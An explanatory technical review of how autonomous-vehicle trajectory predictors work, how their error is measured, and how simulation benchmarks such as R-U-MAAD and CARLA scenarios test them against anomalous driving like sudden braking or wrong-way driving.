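# Robustness of vehicle trajectory prediction to anomalous driving behaviour in urban simulation

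## How vehicles predict the paths of others and how the error is measured

Trajectory prediction estimates where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around an autonomous vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A trajectory predictor is a model that takes in the recent motion of these road users, usually with a map, and outputs their likely future paths. The ego vehicle is the autonomous vehicle that makes the predictions and must act on them, and the target vehicle is the other vehicle whose path it is predicting.

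Nearly all current predictors learn from recordings of real traffic, in which most people drive normally most of the time. Some drivers, however, run red lights, stop abruptly in a moving lane or turn across oncoming traffic. Researchers test predictors against such behaviour largely in simulated cities, where they can repeat a manoeuvre many times with small changes and without putting anyone at risk.

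### What goes in and what comes out

The software of an autonomous vehicle usually runs in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of objects with positions, headings and speeds. Prediction forecasts each object's motion. The planner then chooses a path for the ego vehicle that fits those forecasts, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, criticise the usual benchmarks for testing prediction in isolation and with clean inputs. A smaller prediction error may not lead to better driving.

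A vehicle needs more than a list of detected objects to drive. Mészáros (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving* that the ego vehicle cannot know another driver's intended route, how cautious they are or how much of the scene they have noticed. Two cars can approach a junction identically and then do different things, so a predictor that outputs a single path will often be wrong even when its inputs are accurate.

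*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) defines a scenario as the trajectories of all observed road users, a map, and some extra information, such as which road users to predict (the targets). The last observed moment splits each trajectory into a history and a future, and the length of the future is the prediction horizon. The predictor must estimate the targets' futures from the histories and the map.

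Trajectory predictors work from a short history of each vehicle's motion. In the Waymo benchmark, the predictor gets 1.1 seconds of past motion and must predict the next 8 seconds. At ten samples a second, it has to predict eighty positions from eleven. A driver who has been weaving for half a minute may appear in that history to be drifting slightly to the left.

The output is normally a set of alternative futures, called modes, for each target. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives six as the typical number, each with a confidence score. At a junction, one mode might go straight on, another turn right and a third stop at the line. Most models learn their modes by a rule called winner-takes-all. For each training example, the training procedure finds the mode closest to what the vehicle did and corrects only that mode's path. This lets the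 modes specialise, but Knoche and colleagues describe a side effect: the modes tend to bunch tightly together.

### Families of predictor

The simplest predictor, the constant-velocity baseline, assumes that a vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. It needs only the vehicle's position and velocity, ignores the map and nearby vehicles, and cannot predict manoeuvres. It is still used for comparison because much driving fits its assumption for a few seconds.

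The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic engineers developed for car-following, adds one neighbour: the vehicle in front. It computes the acceleration of a car from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}$$

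Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $a_{\max}$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable deceleration, $s_0$ the gap at standstill and $T$ the time gap that the driver keeps. The desired gap $s^*$ grows as the car closes in on the vehicle ahead, and once it far exceeds the real gap, the acceleration becomes negative. The model can therefore predict that a car approaching a stationary queue will brake, even before braking begins. It does not include steering, so it cannot predict lane changes or turns. It also predicts no braking on an open road, although a distracted or confused driver may brake there.

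Learned predictors replace the formula with patterns from data. The earlier ones were mostly recurrent networks, commonly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a history one time step at a time and update an internal summary. Such a network can detect that a car has been slowing or edging sideways and predict that the movement will continue. The Social-LSTM model accounted for neighbours by pooling the summaries of nearby road users. Wang and colleagues judge that recurrent networks handle time well but are limited in handling space, because simply feeding them map data usually fails to capture how a vehicle relates to a complicated junction. Convolutional networks, which take a top-down image of the scene as input, handled space better but used much of their computation on empty road.

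Lane-graph networks represent the road as a graph instead of an image. In LaneGCN, which Ming Liang and colleagues published in 2020, each node is a short piece of lane, linked to the pieces before and after it and to those on its left and right. The network passes information along these links, and between lanes and vehicles in both directions, before it outputs paths. A car that slows in a lane leading only to the left is probably going to turn left, and a lane-graph network has the information to predict the turn while the car is still pointing straight ahead. Relying on the lanes is likely to be a weakness when a driver does something they do not provide for, such as a U-turn across a solid line, because no links in the graph follow that path.

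*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that transformers now dominate. Their basic operation, attention, lets every element of the scene draw on every other, with learned weights that determine how much each one counts. Wayformer, from Waymo and its research partners, applies attention to histories, neighbours, lanes and traffic lights together. In principle, it can connect a braking car to a pedestrian thirty metres ahead of it without an explicit rule for doing so. MTR, the Motion Transformer, starts from 64 intention points, which are typical end positions found by clustering the endpoints in the training data. It predicts a path towards each point, then keeps six that are not too close together. Endpoints that rarely occur in training will have few intention points near them, which matters for predicting unusual driving.

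The newest designs borrow from language models. DONUT (2025) and MoCAR (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) predict a short stretch of path, move the frame of reference to its end, look up the lanes and neighbours there, and predict the next stretch. MoCAR covers six seconds in four stretches of 1.5 seconds each. This procedure accounts for the different lanes a vehicle faces halfway through a turn. However, errors can build up from one stretch to the next, which Xu and colleagues say happens particularly in rare or sharp manoeuvres.

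### Recorded traffic

Most training data and published scores come from three families of recordings. Argoverse has two versions, nuScenes is a smaller collection with rich sensor data, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has the longest prediction horizon.

| Dataset | Scenes | Cities | Samples per second | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 6 s |
| Argoverse 1 | 324,000 | 2 | 10 | 3 s |
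| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 | 6 | 10 | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | 104,000 | 6 | 10 | 8 s |

Most of the driving in these collections is ordinary because most driving on the roads is ordinary. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the Waymo dataset, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues state that vehicles usually drive straight at a constant velocity. To counter this, they searched a far larger body of recordings for events such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close passes and high accelerations, and they biased the choice of targets towards road users that did not follow a constant-velocity model. The selection of scenes for Argoverse 1 also favoured turns, lane changes and intersections.

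That kind of selection gives a dataset more interesting traffic, but competent drivers still merge and make unprotected left turns every day. Recordings contain only what happened in front of the sensors, and people rarely drive on the wrong side of the road, so searching the recordings will find few examples of it.

The recordings are also cleaner than what a moving car perceives. Waymo produced its tracks offline, with powerful models that could use frames from both before and after a given moment. Ettinger and colleagues did this on purpose, so that researchers could study behaviour without having to deal with sensor noise. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* objects that histories this clean do not reflect the uncertainty a vehicle faces on the road. A predictor's published error therefore reflects mostly ordinary driving with unusually good inputs.

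### Simulated traffic

Simulation lets researchers control what the other drivers do. Research in this area often uses two open simulators, CARLA and SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). CARLA models an urban scene in three dimensions. Its vehicles respond continuously to throttle, brake and steering, and virtual cameras and laser scanners record what the ego vehicle would sense. SUMO models traffic across a whole road network, including the routes vehicles take, when signals change, which vehicles follow which, and which drivers want to change lane. It does not simulate detailed sensor images or physical vehicle control.

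Some researchers run SUMO and CARLA together. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of encounters with ambulances and other emergency vehicles, ran them in lockstep at twenty steps a second. SUMO moved the general traffic. Vehicles that entered a moving circle of roughly 40 to 50 metres around the emergency vehicle joined the set that CARLA tracked and controlled closely. At each step, SUMO supplied the next stretch of route and any lane-change request, and CARLA turned these into pedal and steering commands if the manoeuvre was feasible at that moment. If it was not, the vehicle waited and tried again later.

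Simulation is convenient for prediction research because the simulator logs the exact position of every vehicle. The experimenter cuts the log at some moment, gives the predictor the part before, and compares its output with the part after. However, the simulated drivers behave as they were programmed to, so a predictor trained on real traffic may make errors because of their artificial driving style as much as because of the manoeuvre being tested.

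A smaller problem with comparing models this way is that each released predictor requires a history of fixed length, and that length varies between models. Some of the predictors that Zhu and colleagues tested used three seconds of history at five samples a second, and others used five seconds at ten samples a second. The researchers warn that this may explain part of any difference between the two groups, and regard comparisons within a group as more reliable.

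### Measuring the error

The standard measures are distances in metres between where the predictor put a vehicle and where it really went. Let $y_t$ be the actual position at time step $t$, let $\hat y_t$ be the predicted one, and let the horizon have $n$ steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_n-y_n\rVert .$$

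With several modes, the usual practice is to score only the best of the $k$ on offer:

$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\text{ADE}_j,\qquad \text{minFDE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\text{FDE}_j .$$

Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* that the minimum error is used so that a predictor offering both "turn" and "go straight" is not penalised for the plausible option the driver did not take.

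The miss rate counts failures. Over $N$ cases, with a distance threshold $d$,

$$\text{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{minFDE}_k^{(i)}>d\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if every mode of case $i$ ends more than $d$ metres from the actual final position, and 0 otherwise. Argoverse 2 sets $d$ at 2 metres. Waymo uses a box aligned with the direction of travel, because ending up in the wrong lane is a worse mistake than being a little early or late. Eight seconds ahead, a prediction for a fast vehicle may be up to 6 metres out lengthways and 3 metres sideways, and for a very slow one half as much. Miss rates from the two benchmarks are thus not comparable.

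Two further measures show whether a predicted path is plausible in its surroundings. The off-road rate is the share of predicted trajectories that leave the drivable surface. Navarro and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of cases in which a predicted trajectory comes within a set distance (they use 25 centimetres) of the path that another road user actually took. Ettinger and colleagues use a similar measure, the overlap rate, which takes only the most confident prediction and records whether the vehicle's outline would overlap that of anything else. Definitions vary enough between papers that the figures are hard to compare without checking how each paper calculates them.

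### A braking car

Suppose a target vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) brakes at 5 m/s². It stops after two seconds, having travelled 10 metres. The constant-velocity baseline predicts that it travels 20 metres in that time. Suppose also that a second mode predicts braking at 4 m/s².

| Time | Actual position | Constant speed | Error | Braking at 4 m/s² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.375 m | 5 m | 0.625 m | 4.5 m | 0.125 m |
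| 1.0 s | 7.5 m | 10 m | 2.5 m | 8 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 9.375 m | 15 m | 5.625 m | 10.5 m | 1.125 m |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | 20 m | 10 m | 12 m | 2 m |

For the baseline alone, ADE is the mean of the four errors, 4.69 metres, and FDE is 10 metres. The error grows with the square of time, so the final error is more than twice the average, and any predictor scores worse over a longer horizon.

Adding the second mode lowers minADE to 0.94 metres and minFDE to 2 metres, so the prediction just avoids being a miss under Argoverse 2's 2-metre threshold. If the second mode had braked at 3.9 m/s², its endpoint would have been off by 2.2 metres and the prediction would have counted as a miss, though minADE would have risen only to 1.03 metres.

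The minADE would be 0.94 metres whether the predictor gave the second mode a probability of 90 percent or 1 percent. At 1 percent, a planner that relied on the most likely mode would plan for the car to continue at full speed. Argoverse 2 partly corrects for this with the Brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best mode. The score here is 2.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.98 when $p$ is 0.01. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so a predictor that gives almost no probability to the path closest to the true one still scores far better than one whose best endpoint is 10 metres off.

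Ettinger and colleagues found the same weakness when they allowed a model more modes. Its minADE kept improving, however poor its confidence scores were. To address this, they proposed mean average precision, a measure from object detection that penalises confident wrong answers. Mészáros also objects that minADE and minFDE do not show whether a predictor has covered all the relevant modes, because a single mode close to the actual path is enough for a good score.

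### What current predictors achieve

Xu and colleagues compare models from the past few years on the Argoverse 2 test set. The first column of errors below is for each model's top-ranked predicted path only, and the other two are for the best of six predicted paths.

| Model | Final error, top mode | Final error, best of six | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (2022) | 4.39 m | 1.44 m | 15% |
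| QCNet (2023) | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DeMo (2024) | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
| DONUT (2025) | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% |
| MoCAR (2026) | 4.08 m | 1.17 m | 13% |

Accuracy on the best-of-six measure improved steadily until 2024 and has been nearly flat since. The top-ranked prediction still ends about four metres from the vehicle's true position after six seconds, roughly the length of a car. The six predictions usually include a good one, but the models are much less reliable at ranking it first.

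In Ettinger and colleagues' tests on the Waymo data, richer input reduced the average error for vehicles at eight seconds. The error was 11.0 metres under the constant-velocity baseline, 2.63 metres for an LSTM given only histories, and 1.34 metres once the network also had the map, the traffic signals and the interactions between road users. The difference between the baseline and the LSTM somewhat overstates the LSTM's advantage, because the LSTM had six attempts and the baseline had one, and the targets were chosen partly because they did not move at constant velocity. The improvement from 2.63 to 1.34 metres is better evidence that context helps, since both networks had six attempts.

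A model can have a lower error by these measures and still have a higher collision rate. Navarro and colleagues trained several models on about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, including a small reference network whose input excluded the map and other road users. On ordinary held-out traffic, Wayformer had a best-of-six final error of 2.33 metres, compared with 10.69 metres for the reference network, but its collision rate was 6.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent.

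Scores can also depend on how a model selects the trajectories it reports. Knoche and colleagues used two methods to select six trajectories from the same trained network on the Waymo test set. Concentrating the six around the most likely future gave a final error of 1.03 metres and a miss rate of 12 percent. Spreading them out to cover less likely futures raised the error to 1.33 metres but lowered the miss rate to 9 percent. The second method is presumably more useful for studying unusual manoeuvres, though it would place lower on a leaderboard ranked by distance error.

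A model's overall miss rate can be much lower than its miss rate in harder cases. Xu and colleagues separated out the 3,007 Argoverse 2 validation cases in which the target changed heading by at least 45 degrees. QCNet missed 36 percent of these, against 13 percent of the rest, and MoCAR missed 28 percent against 12. Because sharp turns are a small minority, QCNet's overall miss rate was still only 16 percent. Indaheng and colleagues had found a similar split when they ran LaneGCN in CARLA. It missed fewer than 4 percent of cases when the oncoming vehicle drove nearly straight or made one lane change. In two scenarios with a legal, unprotected left turn, it missed 31 and 49 percent. They suggested that the turning vehicle's more complex behaviour might explain the difference.

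## What counts as anomalous driving

LaneGCN missed up to 49 percent of the legal left turns that Indaheng and colleagues simulated, although nobody in those scenes was driving abnormally. A large prediction error is therefore weak evidence of abnormal driving, and researchers need another way to decide which manoeuvres to call anomalous. They have used "anomalous" to describe driving that is statistically rare, against the rules, dangerous, or unexpected given the scene. Driving the wrong way up a one-way street is all four, but each property can also occur without the others.

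### Rare, illegal, dangerous or unexpected

Rarity, danger and rule-breaking are measured in different ways. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes methods that measure rarity by estimating how probable a given speed or sideways movement is. It treats measures of danger separately. A typical one is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres from a stationary queue and approaching it at 10 m/s has a time-to-collision of two seconds. For rule-breaking, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scores drivers in the Waymo recordings at every frame on how well they keep to the speed limit and a safe distance, then averages the scores for each driver.

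Unexpectedness depends on a forecast. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, took the forecasts of a Waymo predictor as a stand-in for what an observer expects. One of their measures is surprisal,

$$S(x;P)=-\log P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that an earlier forecast gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, an event with an even chance has a surprisal of 0.69, and an event with a chance of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9.

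The examples below each have one property and lack the other three.

| Example | Rare | Against the rules | Dangerous | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An escorted lorry with a permit carries a turbine blade through a town at walking pace | Yes | No | No | No |
| A driver on a clear, dry road keeps up with traffic moving 5 km/h over the limit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two cars pass each other at 80 km/h on a narrow undivided road | No | No | Yes | No |
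| A driver on an empty street signals and pulls in to park | No | No | No | Yes |

One second before the two cars on the undivided road pass each other, they are 44 metres apart. A small steering error could kill both drivers, yet both are driving normally for that road. The parking driver is less dangerous but harder to predict. Parking is common, but a predictor tracking this car would have assigned most of its probability to the car driving on.

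Some definitions combine the properties. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite a 1980 definition by Glauz and Migletz, in which a traffic conflict occurs when a road user does something unusual that will put another at risk of a collision unless someone takes evasive action.

How rare a behaviour is also depends on the setting. Reversing is common in a car park but very rare on a main road. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a dataset with 15 classes of socially complex anomaly simulated in CARLA, bases its labels on the relationship between road users. A child running away from a parent near a road is an anomaly because of where the parent and the road are, whatever the child's speed. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the ego vehicle's own actions and points out that a vehicle can behave normally or abnormally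 in the same unusual scene. A monitor that first inferred what the scene required and then compared this with what the vehicle did caught 77 percent of the anomalies, against 54 percent for one that judged the video in a single step. The two-step monitor also raised more false alarms.

For testing predictors, the most useful definition is rarity given the place and situation. Let $c$ stand for the road layout, the signals, the other road users and the type of vehicle, and let $p(m\mid c)$ be the share of drivers who would make manoeuvre $m$ in those circumstances. The manoeuvre is anomalous if

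$$p(m\mid c)<\varepsilon$$

for some small threshold $\varepsilon$. Here $m$ has to be a kind of manoeuvre, such as "brakes to a stop in a moving lane", because any exact path, down to the centimetre, is improbable. In practice nobody can count $p$ for most situations, so benchmarks rely on people's judgement of it.

This definition does not refer to any predictor, whereas some other work finds anomalies through prediction error. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) does so in recordings from a Californian freeway, then groups the results into patterns such as unstable following, sudden braking and abrupt lane changes. This is a sensible way to search recordings for interesting events, but it would be circular as a basis for testing robustness, because a predictor is bound to do badly on cases chosen because a similar predictor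 did badly on them.

### Other reasons why a prediction fails

The term "corner case" is broader than anomalous driving. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) uses it for a wide range of problems, such as sensor shifts, unusual objects and dangerous interactions. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) sorts corner cases into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. The survey excludes sensor faults, pixel-level anomalies and adversarial attacks because it covers natural events outside the vehicle. Anomalous driving mostly belongs at the scenario level, since an observer usually has to watch for some time to recognise it.

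A sensor fault can make normal driving look abnormal. At ten samples a second, a single position error of 30 centimetres to one side appears as a sideways speed of 3 m/s, even if the driver drove straight.

An unfamiliar road layout can cause large prediction errors even when everyone drives normally. For example, a predictor trained on data without roundabouts may fail on a driver who goes round one as other drivers do.

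Adversarial trajectories differ from behaviour such as wrong-way driving, which is anomalous regardless of how accurately a model predicts it. Researchers can create an adversarial trajectory by using an algorithm to make small changes to a vehicle's path that maximise a predictor's error. The resulting path may look quite ordinary to a human observer.

All of these can produce the same error in metres. Simulation helps separate them, because the experimenter can run a normal and an anomalous manoeuvre on the same road without sensor errors.

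### Before and after the last observed moment

Weaving and wrong-way driving have often begun before the predictor makes its forecast, so the car's past trajectory shows signs of them. In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) simulated a car zigzagging beside an ego vehicle that was about to change lanes. They measured the car's unpredictability as the average distance, over the previous 0.2 seconds, between its actual positions and those an existing predictor had forecast. A planner given this measure delayed its lane change and kept further from the zigzagging car.

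Samavi and colleagues also compared planned paths with real lane changes on highways. Across seven small test sets, including the measure brought the plans 1 to 14 percent closer to what the human drivers did. This suggests that people give erratic drivers nearby more room, although the gain was slight on several roads.

Sudden braking may begin only after the last observed moment. If the scene also contains no cue, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, no predictor can distinguish a car that is about to brake from one that will drive on, so it would be unfair to count the failure to foresee the braking as an error. A test can instead check whether the predictor's modes included braking and gave it a reasonable probability.

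Suppose one car in a hundred brakes hard in a certain situation. The table compares three predictors by surprisal, where lower is better.

| Probability given to braking | Surprisal when the car brakes | Average over all hundred cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.092 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.693 |

A test made up only of braking cars would rank the predictor that gives braking a 50 percent probability first. In traffic, that predictor would make the ego vehicle constantly prepare for stops that almost never come. Over all hundred cars, the predictor with the correct probability of 1 percent does best. A fair test therefore has to include ordinary continuations of the same histories. It also needs a realistic estimate of how often drivers brake like this. A simulator cannot supply that estimate, because the experimenter decides how often its cars brake.

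The same manoeuvre can count as anomalous or not, depending on when the history ends. The car in the earlier example brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² and stops after two seconds. If the history ends as it starts to brake, the constant-velocity baseline's prediction for the moment the car stops is wrong by 10 metres. If the history ends half a second later, when the car has slowed to 7.5 m/s, the error at that moment is only 5.6 metres. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues saw a related effect in two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. They measured surprise by how far a previously unlikely outcome had become likely, and found smaller peaks when the earlier forecast was more recent. Results for "sudden braking" therefore mean little unless researchers also state how long before or after the onset of braking the history ends.

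### R-U-MAAD: one abnormal car in recorded traffic

In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) built a test set called R-U-MAAD from real and simulated driving. They replayed scenes from the Argoverse validation data in a simulator and replaced one vehicle in each scene with a car that a person drove with a keyboard. The car started at the original vehicle's position and speed. A model of its engine and steering turned the key presses into smooth motion, which the researchers tuned to resemble the speeds and accelerations in the original data.

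The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot react. Wiederer and colleagues justify this by assuming that the abnormal driving happens before anyone has time to respond. That is reasonable for a sudden swerve, but harder to accept for several seconds of wrong-way driving, when real drivers would brake or get out of the way. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, presents a dataset in which two people drove simulated cars and could respond to each other. However, that dataset covers only those two cars on a two-lane highway and has 33 abnormal scenes.

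R-U-MAAD has 160 test sequences lasting between 1.7 and 10.1 seconds, half of them normal and half containing an anomaly. Annotators watched each sequence from above and marked when each kind of behaviour began and ended. They labelled 5,695 of the 7,545 time steps normal and 1,412 abnormal, and marked the other 438, mostly transitions, to be ignored in scoring. The labels comprise nine normal classes, including following, turning and changing lanes, and thirteen abnormal classes, which the table groups by the context that makes them abnormal.

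| Abnormal in relation to | Classes | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Map and neighbours | Wrong-way ("ghost") driving, entering the wrong lane | 303 |
| Map only | Leaving the road, cancelling a turn, last-minute turn | 456 |
| Neighbours only | Thwarting a following car, pushing another car away, tailgating, aggressive shearing (left, right) | 458 |
| Neither | Staggering | 92 |
| Depends on the reason | Swerving (left, right) | 103 |

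Aggressive shearing looks like a lane change but takes the car close to oncoming traffic. A detector that ignores other vehicles will probably mistake it for a normal lane change. Labels for both kinds of driving let researchers spot this mistake.

Wiederer and colleagues define abnormal driving as everything "uncommon and rare", but their classes come from a recording script and judgement, without a count of how often each behaviour occurs. Tailgating, for example, is probably not rare on many roads. The list mixes breaches of traffic rules with aggression, inattention and breaches of social rules. They give sudden braking as an example of an abnormal situation, but it has no abnormal class of its own, and "brake" is a normal class.

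They then tested eleven detectors, none of which had been trained on labelled anomalies. Each received 1.6 seconds of motion at a time and output an anomaly score. The auto-encoders did best. These networks learn to compress and reproduce trajectories from ordinary traffic, and a trajectory they reproduce badly gets a high score. One-class methods learn a boundary or a centre for normal driving and measure how far a new trajectory lies from it.

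The table below shows results for the two simplest methods, the three auto-encoders and the best of each kind of one-class method. Average precision here means the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the detector catches more anomalies. Random guessing would score about 20 percent. The last column is the share of normal time steps that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the abnormal ones.

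| Detector | Context it receives | Average precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None | 47.2% | 81% |
| Straight-line interpolation | None | 50.5% | 82% |
| LSTM auto-encoder | None | 59.2% | 78% |
| Graph auto-encoder | Neighbours | 59.7% | 76% |
| LaneGCN auto-encoder | Neighbours and map | 57.2% | 76% |
| LaneGCN, distance from a learned centre | Neighbours and map | 53.1% | 86% |
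| LaneGCN, distance from a learned boundary | Neighbours and map | 51.9% | 82% |

These are weak results. At the threshold in the last column, even for the best detector, only about a quarter of alarms are correct, in a test set where a fifth of the labelled time steps are abnormal. Anomalies are far rarer in real traffic, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower there.

Wiederer and colleagues were surprised that the detectors with extra context did no better than the LSTM, which sees only the target vehicle's own path. About 93 percent of the abnormal time steps belong to classes that the benchmark links, at least in some cases, to the map or neighbouring vehicles. The training task is a likely reason, because a network that only has to reproduce a car's path can do so from the path itself and gains little from learning which lane the car should be in. Wiederer and colleagues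 suggest that new training objectives are needed to make the context useful.

### The Carnegie Mellon benchmark: every car simulated

For *A Simulation-Based Benchmark for Behavioral Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shah, Lepird and colleagues (2021) generated whole scenes in CARLA instead of adding one car to recorded traffic. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios, and recorded them from several viewpoints. The Carnegie Mellon benchmark includes ordinary ("nominal") scenarios, four classes of roadway anomaly, and baseline detectors for comparison. Researchers can use it to test methods that take either raw sensor data or a list of objects and their positions as input.

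Shah and colleagues distinguish anomalies that are visible in a single view, such as an overturned truck, from those that an observer has to infer from behaviour, such as broken glass that a series of vehicles swerve to avoid. The glass may be too small for the ego vehicle to detect, but it can infer from the swerving that something is there. Each driver is doing what most people would do on seeing the glass, so by the definition above the swerves are normal manoeuvres in an abnormal situation. R-U-MAAD also uses the reason for a swerve to decide whether it counts as an interaction with another vehicle, but it labels the swerve abnormal either way.

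The cost of simulating everything, as Wiederer and colleagues see it, is realism, which is why they kept simulation to a single car.

### Hard cases

An ambulance with its siren on slows at a red light and then drives through it. The law in many countries allows this, and most ambulance drivers on an urgent call would do the same, so the manoeuvre is normal if $c$ includes the vehicle type and the siren. But it looks like a car running a red light to a predictor that receives only "vehicle" and a list of positions. *3CSim* (2024), a set of corner cases for CARLA, defines behaviour anomalies as discrepancies between observed and expected behaviour and includes emergency vehicles in unusual positions among them. It seems better to treat the ambulance as normal driving that is scarce in the training data. The problem is then a distribution shift, a difference between the data the predictor was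 trained on and the data it receives in use, and adding the missing information might solve it. SIREN-Bench tests predictors on encounters with emergency vehicles.

Suppose a driver brakes hard for a child whom a parked van hides from the ego vehicle. Nearly everyone who saw the child would brake, so the driver's behaviour is not anomalous. The braking will still be very surprising under the ego vehicle's predictor. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues stress that surprise is always relative to a particular observer, and here only the driver could see the child. A benchmark would be wrong to label the braking abnormal, because the surprise comes from the ego vehicle's blocked view. The predictor should be tested as it would be on any braking that starts after the history ends, except that the parked van is a cue, and a good predictor might give braking a somewhat higher probability beside it.

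Local customs can also break the written rule. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left sometimes goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers often allow it. This "Pittsburgh left" is illegal but familiar there. In a city without the custom, the same turn would be anomalous and much more dangerous because nobody would expect it. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* notes that its scoring method would work on recordings from other countries, to show how far drivers in each place depart from a given rule. A predictor trained where most drivers roll slowly over a stop line may even mispredict a driver who stops completely. Annotators also judge by local habits, so one may mark a gap as tailgating when it is the normal following distance in another city.

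## What it means for a predictor to be robust

A predictor trained on driving in one city tends to make larger errors in another, and it may do worse still when a driver there behaves unusually. Researchers call a predictor robust if it performs well despite such changes. They judge robustness in three ways, which can rank the same models differently.

### Absolute error, degradation and advantage

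Let $E_o$ be a predictor's error on ordinary cases, $E_a$ its error on abnormal or unfamiliar ones, and $B_a$ the error of a simple baseline on the same abnormal or unfamiliar cases. A predictor could be called robust if its absolute error $E_a$ is low, if its accuracy degrades little, so that $E_a/E_o$ is close to 1, or if it keeps its advantage over the baseline, so that $B_a/E_a$ stays well above 1.

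Absolute error matters most for a vehicle on the road, because the vehicle has to act on the current prediction however good earlier ones were. But absolute error depends heavily on how hard the cases are to predict. An error of three metres would be poor for cars in a queue but very good for cars pulling out of hidden driveways.

Degradation compares a predictor's error on anomalous driving with its own error on normal driving, so a bad predictor can score well. Suppose a model predicts that every vehicle will stay where it is. After six seconds, its error is 60 metres for a car that keeps driving at 10 m/s, but only 10 metres for a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and stops. Its error falls by 83 percent when drivers brake hard, so the model would count as extremely robust by degradation alone, even though it is useless as a predictor.

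A learned model's advantage over a baseline shows whether the model is still worth using. *CAMNet* (2025) tested models trained on Argoverse 2, without further training, on a dataset built from status messages that vehicles broadcast by radio. The constant-velocity baseline did best, so the learned models had lost their advantage. The weakness of this definition is that the result depends on the baseline. Constant velocity cannot predict manoeuvres, so a learned predictor's advantage over it can grow when driving becomes abnormal, even if the predictor's error doubles.

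A paper that gives all four errors lets readers apply any of these definitions. A percentage rise on its own does not.

### Selected slices and altered data

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, divide robustness tests into two groups. Tests on sliced data use a subset of real recordings, chosen for example by danger, type of trajectory or location. Tests on perturbed data alter the recordings, for instance by deleting road users or adding noise to their positions. Most of the 17 papers they found on the subject used perturbed data, which is the easier approach. Recordings contain few rare events, so testing on a slice of them requires a great deal of data, while altered recordings may show behaviour that no real driver would produce.

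The survey describes robustness as giving consistent outputs when the history changes slightly. That is reasonable for sensor noise, which does not change where the driver is going, but not for anomalous driving, because a predictor should change its output when a driver starts to weave. The survey also distinguishes adversarial robustness, against worst-case changes to the input, from natural robustness, against changes that still reflect normal driving. Anomalous driving, such as a drunk driver travelling on the wrong side of the road, fits neither category well.

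*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) shows why the constant-velocity baseline is useful. It compares models on the trajectories that Waymo selected as prediction targets, about 7 percent of the total, and then on all the others. On the selected vehicles, a convolutional network called MotionCNN had an average error of 1.48 metres, against 3.89 for the baseline. On the other vehicles its error was 0.81 metres, against 0.64. MotionCNN had trained only on the selected trajectories, so ordinary driving was the unfamiliar case. Its error still fell by 46 percent because ordinary driving is easier, so it would look robust if judged only by how much its performance degraded. But its error on ordinary driving was larger than the baseline's, even though it was allowed six predictions and the baseline only one.

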